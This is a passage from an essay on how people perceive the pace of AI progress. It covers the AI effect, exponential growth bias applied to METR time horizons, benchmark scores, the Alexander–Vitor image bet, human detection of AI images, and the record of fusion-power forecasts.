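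By February 2026, coverage had swung the other way, and Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described excitement and unease over METR's graph. It isn't clear that either mood in the coverage changed public opinion much. In Quinnipiac's March poll, seven months after GPT-5, Americans who thought AI was advancing faster than they had expected still far outnumbered those who thought it was advancing more slowly. If talk of a plateau had convinced many people, the effect had mostly worn off. But polls taken at different times can't isolate the effect of news coverage, and the claim that launches shape the public's sense of pace is plausible but unproven.

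### The AI effect

People can also notice an achievement but discount it, because they stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This habit is called the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck wrote in her 1979 history *Machines Who Think* that whenever someone got a computer to do something clever, such as play good checkers, critics replied that this wasn't thinking. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published the same year, Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with a shorter version, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

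People often stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The usual example is chess, which researchers long treated as a test of machine intelligence. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many people put the victory down to fast calculation. Software that reads printed text or plans a route also began as AI research, and few people think of it as intelligent now. If people discount each success in this way, machines will seem as far from real intelligence as ever, however much they improve.

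The critics had a point about chess. Deep Blue could only play chess, and researchers learned from its victory that a machine could play it superbly without general intelligence. It is reasonable to change one's mind about what a task requires, but not solely because a machine has succeeded at it.

The results of two YouGov polls from the summer of 2026 look a bit like the AI effect. In June, far more Americans rated AI worse than humans at thinking and reasoning than rated it better. In July, when YouGov asked about *answering questions* that require complex reasoning, 33 percent said AI was better and 28 percent said it was worse. Opinion probably didn't move that far in a few weeks. Some people may accept that AI gives better answers to hard questions but not want to call what it does thinking. Other differences between the polls could also explain the gap, and the historical examples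 are mostly stories about critics, so neither the polls nor the examples show how common the effect is among the public.

### When a quantity keeps doubling

People who judge AI progress by measurements rather than product launches can still expect too little, because people are bad at imagining growth that builds on itself, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. W. A. Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria measured this bias in 1975 by showing people the start of a growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asking them to continue it by intuition.

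*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a later paper by Timmers and Wagenaar, summarizes the result. When a series multiplied by e^b at each step, people continued it as if it multiplied by αe^(βb). Here α was usually close to 1, and β is the fraction of the growth rate that people took into account. For most people, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the paper's example, an index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. It should reach 22,026 by 1980, but a person with α at 1 and β at 0.2 would predict about 400.

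More data doesn't seem to help, according to the follow-up study *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. People do better when the series is reversed so that the numbers fall. When Timmers and Wagenaar showed Dutch students falling numbers, about a quarter of the students extrapolated correctly. The scale of a graph matters too. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, found that people underestimated growth most when the graph had an ordinary linear scale and the epidemic was already well advanced.

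Education does little to keep people from underestimating exponential growth. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 227 students at Swiss universities to imagine a country with 974 cases of a disease and estimate how many it would have after 30 days (*Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021). One group read that cases grew by 26 percent a day, and the other that they doubled every three days. These are the same rate, and the right answer is about a million. The median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. Most students in both groups correctly guessed that the others would answer too low, but knowing about the bias did not prevent them from making the same mistake.

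METR's figures are a good test of one's own intuition. Suppose that a time horizon of 27 hours doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November 2026. It would double about 3.3 times in a year, growing about tenfold. Someone who expects linear growth would see that it gained 13.5 hours in the last 3.6 months and add the same amount for every 3.6 months that follow.

| Months from now | Doubling every 3.6 months | Adding 13.5 hours every 3.6 months |
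| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 3.6 | 54 hours | 40.5 hours |
| 7.2 | 108 hours | 54 hours |
| 10.8 | 216 hours | 67.5 hours |
| 12 | about 270 hours | 72 hours |

The straight line's 72 hours equals nine eight-hour days of human work, and the doubling trend's 270 hours equals nearly seven 40-hour weeks. A person who perceived only a fifth of the growth rate, like most of those who saw numbers in 1975, would expect 43 hours. After two years, the doubling trend would reach about 2,700 hours and the straight line 117.

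Working through the steps, as in the table, seems to help. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, told Americans that coronavirus cases were doubling every three days and asked them to estimate the number 15 days ahead. Those who estimated in three-day steps gave final figures 173 percent higher than those who estimated only the final number.

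These experiments establish the bias for number series and epidemics, but none was about AI. We also can't tell from the bias whether a trend will last. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. If it does, a straight-line forecast could turn out to be more accurate.

More importantly, most people have never seen a series of time horizons, so they can't be extrapolating one badly. The public members of the LEAP panel did see a recent figure, but their median forecast for eight-hour tasks, 2037, was later than even a straight-line projection would give. Someone who started from their forecast for the end of 2026 and perceived only a fifth of the growth rate would have expected such tasks in late 2031. Exponential growth bias may explain some of their caution, but probably not all.

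### Reading a benchmark score

People can also misjudge the pace of progress by counting percentage points on a benchmark. If a score doubles every six months, it goes from 2 percent to 4, 8, 16 and 32 in two years. The first six months add two points and the last six add sixteen, so someone watching the points will see stagnation and then a sudden leap, even though the pace never changed. Todd admits making this mistake in forecasts of early 2025, by treating a rise from 2 to 4 percent as equivalent to one from 10 to 12.

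A score can't keep doubling once it passes 50 percent, so it is often better to compare odds, the number of problems solved for each one unsolved. Going from 2 to 4 percent multiplies the odds by 2.04, while going from 10 to 12 percent, also a two-point gain, multiplies them by only 1.23. Going from 10 to 20 percent multiplies them by 2.25, as does going from 80 to 90 percent. If each equal step in ability multiplies the odds by the same amount, the rise from 2 to 4 percent reflects almost as much progress as the rise from 10 to 20.

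On a test of 50 questions, going from 2 to 4 percent means getting one more answer right, which could easily be luck. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no measure with units of equal size, like degrees Celsius for temperature. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better. In some cases the first success matters more than all the later ones. Lewis points out that an AI that makes scientific breakthroughs at all would be transformative, even if most of its attempts failed.

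## How fast did AI image generation improve, and did people see it?

Image generation is the easiest part of AI for people to judge without a benchmark, since anyone can compare a picture with its prompt. If the public saw the pace of progress correctly anywhere, it should be here. The pictures improved quickly, and a public bet left an unusually good record of the pace. It is harder to establish whether people noticed, because someone who mistakes an AI picture for a photograph doesn't know there was any progress to notice.

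### From DALL-E 2 to the models of late 2026

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022. It could draw almost any object in almost any style, but it often got the relations between objects wrong. Surge AI, a company that pays people to rate the output of AI models, asked it for a red cat sitting on a blue dog beside a purple lake, while a black pig flew overhead. None of the pictures had a blue dog or a flying pig, and in two of them the cat sat on the pig. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, which here means drawing both the objects and the relations between them as the prompt describes.

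Rivals appeared within months. Google announced Imagen in May 2022 and Parti in June, and Midjourney and Stable Diffusion followed in July and August, according to Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion, so hobbyists began running and modifying it at home. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, released in autumn 2023, made much better-looking pictures but still got most complicated scenes wrong.

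The image generator that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in March 2025 could follow a prompt that specified several objects, the relations between them and a style. It brought in 100 million new users in a week, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Editing improved next. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, known as Nano Banana, came out in August 2025 and let people change a picture by describing the change. The developer Max Woolf asked it for five edits at once to a picture of a skull-shaped pancake, including a strawberry in one eye socket and a blackberry in the other, and found that it followed instructions far better than its competitors. It was still bad at long texts. When Woolf asked for a paragraph in refrigerator magnets, the words turned into nonsense such as "dramathicol". By December 2025, after Google had released Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI had updated its own model, Willison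 thought both companies' models were usable for graphics with a lot of text.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and version 2.5 in September. The September model was better at following instructions over several rounds of editing and at preserving the people or things in a user's own photos (Willison, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*). In November, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced short animations and a 50 percent increase in speed. The same month, Google added its latest model, Nano Banana 2.1, to its Google Pics app. The model produces sharper lettering and is less likely to make edits the user didn't ask for (Gangwar, 2026, *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*). Most of these recent gains matter to people who make pictures but would be hard to notice for someone who sees only the finished picture.

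### The bet between Alexander and Vitor

In June 2022, Scott Alexander wrote that DALL-E 2's trouble with compositionality would probably go away after a few months of research, perhaps with only a slightly better language model. Vitor, a commenter who thought the problem might be as hard as human-level AI, offered to bet against that prediction.

They bet $100 and agreed on five scenes to test. On June 1, 2025, Alexander would choose the best image model available and have it draw each scene ten times. He would win if, for at least three of the five scenes, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. Because some models of the time would not draw people, the pictures could show robots instead.

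The table shows which scenes a leading model got right at five points, in the opinion of whoever was judging at the time.

| Scene | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, Sept. 2022 | DALL-E 3, Jan. 2024 | Imagen 3, Dec. 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, a raven on her shoulder, a key in the raven's mouth | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
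| Digital art: a child crosses a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox that is wearing lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Judge | Alexander | Surge AI | Surge AI | Alexander | Gwern |

Alexander first claimed victory in September 2022, three months into a three-year bet. Google had let him run the prompts on Imagen, and he counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. The other models he tried fell short, though Parti came close, getting two scenes right within ten pictures and a third in the eleventh.

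Readers objected that Alexander was judging his own bet too generously, and Surge AI offered to have its raters check. Nine of ten raters accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the llama, because what Alexander took for a bell looked to some of them like a globe. Nobody thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs were orange. Surge AI also showed its raters Imagen's pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail. When 20 raters compared Imagen with DALL-E 2 on all five scenes, they preferred Imagen on three and DALL-E 2 on two. People with no stake in the bet saw only a small advance where Alexander had seen a decisive one, and he withdrew the claim.

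Forecasters expected Alexander to win soon anyway. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) collected forecasts from 85 people on whether a model would satisfy Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, by the end of 2023. Their combined forecast was 90 percent, compared with the 62 percent that Alexander reports from prediction markets. Chen's company tested again in January 2024, with five raters and ten pictures per scene from each of two models. Surge AI reports that none of Midjourney's 50 pictures was right. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine pictures out of ten and the farmer in two, and failed the other three scenes every time. The Metaculus forecast therefore has a Brier score of 0.81, more than twice as bad as the prediction markets' 0.38. One miss doesn't show that Metaculus users are bad forecasters, but they didn't underestimate AI in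 this case.

In December 2024, Alexander counted three correct scenes from Google's Imagen 3, which would have been enough to win. He couldn't reach Chen to confirm it and decided to wait for the deadline. On June 1, 2025, GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Astral Codex Ten says that the winning model came out in May 2025, but OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o's image generator is dated March 25, 2025, and Willison also puts the launch in March. The model that passed the test was therefore available to the public almost ten weeks before the deadline. The May date may come from confusion with the chatbot GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024.

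The scores understate the last step, from three scenes to five. A scene counts if at least one picture in ten is right, so a model that draws it correctly with probability *p* passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which is 65 percent when *p* = 0.1. DALL-E 3 earned one point for the cat, which it got right nine times in ten, and one for the farmer, which it got right twice in ten. GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first picture. A model with a 50 percent chance of success per picture would do that only about 3 percent of the time, so GPT-4o was probably a good deal more reliable than that. For someone who wants a usable picture, the step from three to five may have been larger than the step from zero to three.

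Vitor was clearly too pessimistic about the date. Alexander won the bet, but it took two and a half years even by his own count, not the few months he had originally expected, and the forecasters on Metaculus were at least a year too early. Progress was therefore faster than the sceptics expected but slower than the enthusiasts expected, even though the bet is a favourite example of AI beating expectations.

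The evidence from the bet is also mixed on whether solving the problem required an entirely new approach that went beyond language models, as some of Alexander's critics had said it would. GPT-4o used a different method from DALL-E 2, but one closer to how language models work. Imagen 3 got its three scenes right with diffusion, the method DALL-E 2 had used.

### Marcus's reply

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet, but not that AI had "mastered" compositionality, as Alexander's post implied. He thought the bet had been a poor test from the start. The five prompts had been online for three years, so they could have ended up in the training data, and a company could have deliberately trained its model on similar pictures. Even without such training, success on five prompts wouldn't establish a general skill.

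Marcus found new failures within minutes. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters lined up on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a doctor who was carrying a bicycle without wheels, and a child who was carrying a donkey. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. The model also made mistakes labeling the parts of an object. In less than an hour, Marcus had half a dozen failures that he thought a teenager would spot. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because he thinks language models have built-in limits.

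Memorized prompts can't explain all of GPT-4o's successes, because Marcus himself reports that it correctly drew a new scene, in which a scientist in a nightclub held a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Alexander had already published a failure, in which the model couldn't quite draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven with a key in its mouth. Both writers agreed that GPT-4o could handle new scenes of moderate difficulty and failed on harder ones, but they disagreed about what the failures meant. Alexander compared the model to a person who hears a long instruction once and can't hold all of it in mind, while Marcus took the failures as a sign that it lacked the general skill.

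Simple arithmetic supports Alexander. If a prompt contains ten details and a model gets each right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole picture will be right only 35 percent of the time. At 99 percent per detail, that rises to 90 percent. A model that improves steadily can therefore seem to fail at long prompts for years and then suddenly look competent. But GPT-4o's errors on the stage prompt weren't spread evenly over the details. The errors Marcus lists all involve the number of parts, and each time the model drew a number closer to the usual one than he had requested. This looks more like a tendency to draw things as they normally appear than like random error. DALL-E 2 had the same problem when it put the lipstick on the astronaut.

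The models of 2026 do much better on at least some prompts of this kind. In 2022, Marcus used a horse riding an astronaut as an example of what image models got wrong, since they tended to put the astronaut on the horse. In April 2026, a Twitter user asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 for a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican that is riding a bicycle. Willison shows the resulting image, which has all four in the right order. The model also added details that the prompt didn't request, giving the astronaut toes that can grip and including a road sign that reads "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS".

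This doesn't refute Marcus's prediction, because the horse picture tests who is on top of whom, while Marcus's stage prompt mostly tested unusual numbers of arms, heads and wheels. Small mistakes also persist, at least in cheaper models. In June 2026, Google's Nano Banana 2 Lite drew a detailed woodland fair for Willison but misspelled "Forest Festival" in two ways. A fair check would run Marcus's stage prompt ten times on the newest models, along with some unpublished prompts.

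Scoring the prediction at the end of 2027 will take care, because how "easy to find" failures are depends on how hard the tester tries. A determined tester can add details to a prompt until any model fails, and a human illustrator with one attempt and no chance to check the drawing would eventually fail too. A reasonable standard is Marcus's own experience in 2025, when he found half a dozen obvious failures within an hour, using prompts no longer than the stage prompt.

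### Can people tell AI pictures from real ones?

To measure how realistic AI pictures are, researchers usually mix them with human-made ones and ask people which are which. If half the pictures are AI-made, guessing gives a score of about 50 percent. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), each participant judged 100 images, and the average score was 61.3 percent. In Alexander's AI Art Turing Test in late 2024, about 11,000 people sorted fifty hand-picked pictures, and the median score was 60 percent.

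Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz produced a much larger data set. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analyzed the games that 12,500 people completed in the first week of August 2024. The players made about 287,000 judgements, and 62 percent were correct. They did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes. Since about two-thirds of the pictures they saw were AI-made, a player who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67 percent. The image that misled the most people was a real photograph of American soldiers in Afghanistan, with strange light and a helicopter whose rotor blades seemed frozen. Only 12.6 percent of players recognized it as real.

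Later experiments tested newer models or more carefully chosen pictures. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025) describes one by researchers at Northwestern University. Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports a small online test with pictures of men and women. Kim and Kim's *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) tested portraits on adults aged 20 to 69. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef's *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) used the kind of photographs people submit in insurance claims and consumer disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts.

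| Experiment | People | AI pictures | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roca and colleagues | 12,500 | Mixed subjects, some with visible mistakes | 62% |
| Kellogg Insight | More than 50,000 | The most photorealistic 450 of 3,000 | 76% on AI pictures, 74% on real ones |
| Pavão | 165 | The most realistic of several tries with Midjourney v7 | 54% |
| Kim and Kim | 1,664 | Portraits by GPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 85% |
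| Tan and colleagues | 136 | Everyday evidence by six models, with no selection | 65% |

These scores don't fall over time, as they might if pictures were getting more realistic, but the experiments differ too much for their averages to show a trend. Pavão and the two Kims both tested pictures of people made by 2025 models, and their results are 31 percentage points apart. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most convincing picture, which makes the test harder. In a second Northwestern experiment, which used unselected pictures, people spotted the AI pictures much more easily. Longer viewing also helped Northwestern's participants, who recognized 72 percent of AI pictures after one second and 80 percent after ten.

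Age probably matters more than any of this. In a follow-up to the portrait study, people in their 20s were right about 88 percent of the time and people in their 60s about 66 percent (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*). The researchers attribute the high overall score partly to a "narrow and clean" task, in which people saw one portrait at a time from a small pool. They also suggest that people may be learning to recognize AI pictures as they see more of them, though their data can't test this. If so, detection scores could stay level for years while the pictures improved.

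Comparing models within a single experiment avoids most of these problems. Tan and colleagues gave six models the same 200 descriptions and showed the results to one group of participants. People recognized 93 percent of the pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus and 83 percent of those from Tencent's Hunyuan-Image-3.0. They recognized 62 percent of the pictures from Google's Nano Banana and 48.5 percent of those from Nano Banana Pro, which Google released about three months later. The rates for OpenAI's model and for Flux-2-Max, from the German company Black Forest Labs, were also close to 50 percent.

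Tan and colleagues call the results for the two strongest models indistinguishable from chance, which slightly underrates the participants. Participants called 36 percent of the real photographs fake, a lower rate than for Nano Banana Pro's pictures. Their average accuracy across the two kinds of picture was about 56 percent, slightly better than guessing. They had this advantage only because they knew that some of the pictures were fake, a warning that people scrolling through a news feed usually don't get.

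Automated detectors have had growing trouble too. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested several existing detectors on 10,866 AI-generated images that had circulated online from 2023 to 2025. The detectors caught a smaller share of the newer images, while their rate of false alarms on real images stayed about the same. The newer images may just differ from those used to build the detectors, so this doesn't prove that they look more real to people. But the study used the same detectors on images from all three years, and none of the experiments on people covered that long a period with a consistent test.

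### Why people can miss the improvement

Once viewers call a model's pictures fake no more often than photographs, they can't see any further gain in realism, but the pictures may still improve in ways that other methods can measure. In Kim and colleagues' test, the best AI model of July 2026 identified 93 percent of the portraits correctly, more than people in their 20s did, so the pictures must have contained clues that most people missed.

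People also get a biased sample of AI pictures, because they only know about the ones they recognize. Suppose someone sees ten pictures by Qwen-Image-Plus and ten by Nano Banana Pro, and recognizes them at the rates that Tan and colleagues found. They will notice about nine of the Qwen-Image-Plus pictures and five of the Nano Banana Pro ones, so about two-thirds of the AI pictures they know about will come from the weaker model. Pavão suspects that this makes people overconfident, since they remember the fakes they caught and never learn about the ones that fooled them. As the best models improve, people recognize fewer of their pictures, so their idea of what AI pictures look like depends more on the worst models.

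Viewers usually don't see the prompt either. A picture of an astronaut holding a fox looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that the fox was supposed to be wearing lipstick, and Surge AI's raters didn't notice the missing lipstick when they saw only the picture. Compositionality, which Alexander and Vitor bet on, is therefore nearly impossible to see without the prompt. People have to make pictures themselves to notice that a model now does what they ask, and in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll only 24 percent of Americans said they had made images with AI. OpenAI says users make four billion images a week with its models alone, but most of the public judges image generators by pictures that other people chose to share.

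Some people dislike AI art because they think it is bad. Others object that companies trained the models on artists' work without permission, or that the models take paid work away from illustrators, and those objections apply however good the pictures are. Alexander's art test separated judgments of quality from these objections by having participants pick their favourite picture without knowing who or what had made it. Among the roughly 1,300 participants who said they loathed AI art, the two most popular pictures were both AI-made. The participants were Alexander's readers and Alexander chose the pictures, so the result may not hold for the general public. Kim and Kim's portrait study points the same way, however, as it found practically no correlation between people's attitude to AI and how well they recognized AI portraits.

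Knowing whether the public saw AI images improve would require asking the same people every year how good they think the images are, and nobody seems to have done that. The available evidence suggests that people easily noticed the early improvement, when models stopped producing mangled hands and astronauts that were half fox, but that those who don't use the models have little chance of noticing much of what has changed since 2025.

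### Why image generation improved so quickly

Engineers could train image generators on the huge number of captioned pictures already on the web, where people describe their photographs for search engines, shops and blind readers. Conceptual 12M, the collection from which Pavão took real photographs and their descriptions, has about 12 million captioned pictures and is small compared with the collections used to train the leading models. Fusion researchers, by contrast, have to build a machine before they can collect data from it.

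Testing a large image model is also cheap, though training one is expensive. In December 2025, Willison paid about 20 cents for a picture from OpenAI's best image model at the time. At that price, the 50 pictures that Alexander's bet allowed would cost about ten dollars. OpenAI's current model can make a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds, so developers can see the effect of a change almost immediately.

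Anyone can also check the result. Surge AI needed only five raters and no special equipment to decide that DALL-E 3 had failed the llama scene, although the raters' trouble with red and orange basketballs shows that even simple scenes can be disputed. Roca and colleagues note that developers commonly adjust image models according to which pictures people prefer. They suggest that this favoured beauty over realism, which is why so many AI pictures look like glossy studio photographs. If so, the familiar "AI look" partly reflects people's preferences rather than the limits of the models.

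Small errors rarely matter much in a picture. A user who gets one good picture in ten tries can delete the other nine, so a model becomes useful long before it becomes reliable. DALL-E 3 was already popular while it still failed three of Alexander's five scenes on every try. Once a model is ready, a company can release it to millions of people at once, as OpenAI did in March 2025. Those users show the company what people want and where the model fails.

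These explanations are plausible, but they were made in hindsight, and it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed. Competition and investment surely helped too. Image generators have also benefited from work on chatbots, because newer ones such as GPT-4o's use the same basic method as chatbots. Alexander's guess in 2022 that a better language model would solve most of the problem has proved more accurate than his guess about how long it would take.

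### What pictures reveal about the rest of AI

A good AI picture is solid evidence that some model can sometimes make such a picture, but not that it can do so reliably, because the viewer doesn't know how many attempts the user threw away. A bad picture is weaker evidence of what AI can do, because the viewer can't tell whether it came from the best current model, a cheap one or one that is three years old. Tan and colleagues' six models were all available at the same time, yet their images ranged from easy to spot as AI-generated to nearly undetectable.

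The history of image generation shows that an AI failure can look fundamental and still disappear within a few years. Vitor argued, sensibly, that DALL-E 2 made mistakes because it had no internal model of the world. Someone who makes a similar argument about a current failure may be right, but should probably be less confident than Vitor was. Alexander goes further and concludes that real understanding is just pattern-matching at a deeper level. We can't tell from pictures whether this is true because, as Marcus points out, very different mechanisms can produce the same output.

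It is harder to infer from image generation how fast other parts of AI will improve. An image generator can be a good product even if it fails one time in ten, but a self-driving car that failed at one junction in ten would be dangerous. Programming resembles image generation in that each attempt takes few resources and a computer can often check the result, so fast progress there is less surprising. Medical treatments take years to test, and better image generation does not shorten clinical trials.

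Pictures can also make AI progress look slower than it is. Realism has an upper limit, because a picture can't look more like a photograph than a photograph does, and the best models are close to that limit. Someone who finds that AI images look about as good in late 2026 as they did in 2025 may therefore conclude that AI has stopped improving. Most of what people want from AI, such as working software or a correct diagnosis, isn't close to any such limit, so pictures are now a poor place to look for signs of a slowdown.

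## What was predicted about fusion power, and what happened?

People who doubt forecasts about AI can point to fusion power, which according to an old joke is thirty years away and always will be. A handful of well-known promises about fusion did fail completely. The joke is less fair to researchers who have published estimates since the late 1980s, because most of their dates are still in the future. Fusion experiments have also made considerable progress.

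### Promises with dates

In the table below, the claims from 1951, 1958, 1980 and 2014 come from Fumento's *State of the Union* (2017), a sceptical essay on fusion's history. Bhabha's 1955 forecast comes from the book review *Fusion history beyond the fiascos*, the 1968 forecast from Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*, and the two 2010 forecasts from the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking.

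| Year | Who | Claim | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1951 | Juan Perón, president of Argentina | Argentina has already achieved controlled fusion | The results were fraudulent |
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha, physicist | Someone will find a method for controlled fusion within two decades | No experiment had passed a gain of one by 1975 |
| 1958 | John Cockcroft, head of Britain's ZETA project | 90 percent certain that ZETA has achieved fusion | A retraction followed |
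| 1968 | David Rose, fusion researcher | Fusion might reach the grid in 25 to 35 years | No fusion power by 2003 |
| 1980 | US government | National goal of a demonstration plant around 2000 | No plant |
| 2010 | Ed Moses, director of the National Ignition Facility (NIF) | "Clean fusion power this decade" is possible | No fusion power by 2020 |
| 2010 | Danny Hillis, a founder of Long Now | An experiment will release more usable energy than it took to ignite, by the end of 2020 | Two years late, or still unmet |
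| 2014 | Lockheed Martin, aerospace company | A working compact reactor within about ten years | Little beyond an early experiment by 2017 |

Perón and Cockcroft both said they thought fusion had already been achieved, rather than forecasting when it would be. Perón announced on March 24, 1951 that Argentina had "completed thermonuclear reactions under conditions of control", and predicted that people would buy the energy in bottles. A year later he cancelled the programme. Cockcroft seems to have been honestly mistaken. His 90 percent confidence would get a Brier score of 0.81, the same as the Metaculus forecast on Alexander's image bet. Episodes like these probably did a lot to shape fusion's reputation, but they are evidence of how carefully people checked their results, and only indirect evidence of how well people predict dates.

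Rose was more careful than the headline, "Power within 30 years", suggests. He thought full-scale development *could* begin within five years and that getting fusion into the grid *might* take another 20 to 30. Even the longest of these estimates would have put fusion in the grid by 2003. Temming notes that fifty years after Rose's forecast, even optimists did not expect the first plants before 2040.

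In 1980, when many people expected fossil fuels to run short, President Carter signed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, whose stated aim was "a magnetic fusion demonstration plant at the turn of the twenty-first century". The plant was not built, but this is a failure of policy more than of forecasting, because a government can adopt a goal without believing that it will probably meet it.

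Moses's forecast is harder to excuse. NIF had opened the year before, and its managers were aiming for ignition in 2010, a date they later moved to 2012. Ignition means that the fuel releases more energy than the lasers deliver to the target. For Moses to be right, NIF had to achieve ignition roughly on schedule, and then someone had to design and build a power plant on the same principle, all within ten years. NIF took twelve years to achieve ignition.

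Hillis made a much more modest prediction and came close. The Long Now Foundation treats NIF's December 2022 shot as the event he predicted, two years late. But he specified "more harnessable energy than was used to ignite it", and no experiment has achieved that yet if the energy used includes the electricity that ran the lasers.

Sceptics made mistakes about NIF too. Stephen Bodner, a physicist who had worked on fusion at the same laboratory, predicted in a 1995 paper that NIF would not ignite. In 2016 the US Department of Energy wrote that the question was *if* the facility could reach ignition in its current configuration, "and not when". Fumento's 2017 essay treats NIF as one more disappointment. NIF reached ignition in 2022, although by then its lasers delivered somewhat more energy than in 2016.

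### What 45 publications said

Famous failures are a poor sample of forecasts because people rarely collect the unremarkable ones. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) sought a broader sample for *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* by searching Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar for phrases such as "years away" and following up the references. They found 45 publications from 1985 to 2022, including journal articles, government reports and magazine pieces.

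The researchers recorded how many years away each publication put fusion power, using the midpoint if it gave a range. A few publications gave more than one figure, so there are 49 in all. Of these, 23 are for a demonstration plant, meaning the first to send fusion power to the grid, and 26 are for a commercial plant. When a publication didn't specify the type of plant, the researchers decided from the context. They then plotted the figures against the year of publication and fitted a straight line and a curve to each group.

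They conclude that fusion was predicted to be 19.3 years away three decades ago, 28.3 two decades ago, 27.8 one decade ago and 17.8 at the time of writing. These figures match their curve for demonstration plants, with 2022 as the present. Adding each figure to its year gives predicted dates of about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040.

| Year | Years away, from the fitted curve | Promised date |
| --- | --- | --- |
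| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

Between 1992 and 2012, the predicted date for fusion power receded by about 28 years. The joke that fusion is always the same number of years away implies a delay of only 20. *Fusion power's future* (Turchi, 2022) gives a version of the joke in which the wait grows with the age of the research. If the curve of predicted dates is right, researchers stopped postponing the date around 2012, and it did not move over the next ten years.

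Takeda and colleagues see this as accelerating progress, and say that the joke is wrong, "technically speaking". Their conclusion depends a lot on the starting year. Over the full thirty years, the wait shrank by only a year and a half. When Takeda summarized the paper for Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, he compared 28.3 years with 17.8 and didn't mention the 19.3. He also co-founded the fusion company Kyoto Fusioneering, which gives him a stake in the field but doesn't make the numbers wrong.

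### How fast does the promised date recede?

The straight lines are less flattering. They give a constant rate of change over the whole period, and a little algebra turns that rate into a measure of how well forecasters stick to their dates. The years-away figure *Y* is the promised date *D* minus the current year *t*:

*Y* = *D* − *t*

If forecasters stick to a date, *D* is constant and *Y* falls by one every year, so the slope is −1. If fusion is "always 30 years away", *Y* is constant, the slope is 0, and *D* recedes by one year every year. For any slope *s*, the promised date recedes by 1 + *s* years per year.

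The paper is inconsistent about which milestone came closer faster. One sentence gives a slope of −0.43 for first power generation and −0.25 for commercial plants, but the next sentence and the table of regression results have it the other way round. The table is correct. Fitting a line to the 23 figures the paper lists for first power generation gives −0.25.

| | Slope | Promised date recedes by | Date promised in 1992 | Date promised in 2022 |
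| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration plant | −0.25 | 0.75 years per year | 2021 | 2043 |
| Commercial plant | −0.43 | 0.57 years per year | 2038 | 2055 |

By these trend lines, the expected date of a demonstration plant slipped by about twenty-two and a half years between 1992 and 2022, so the plant got only about seven and a half years closer in those thirty years. The joke that fusion is always decades away is therefore only a slight exaggeration.

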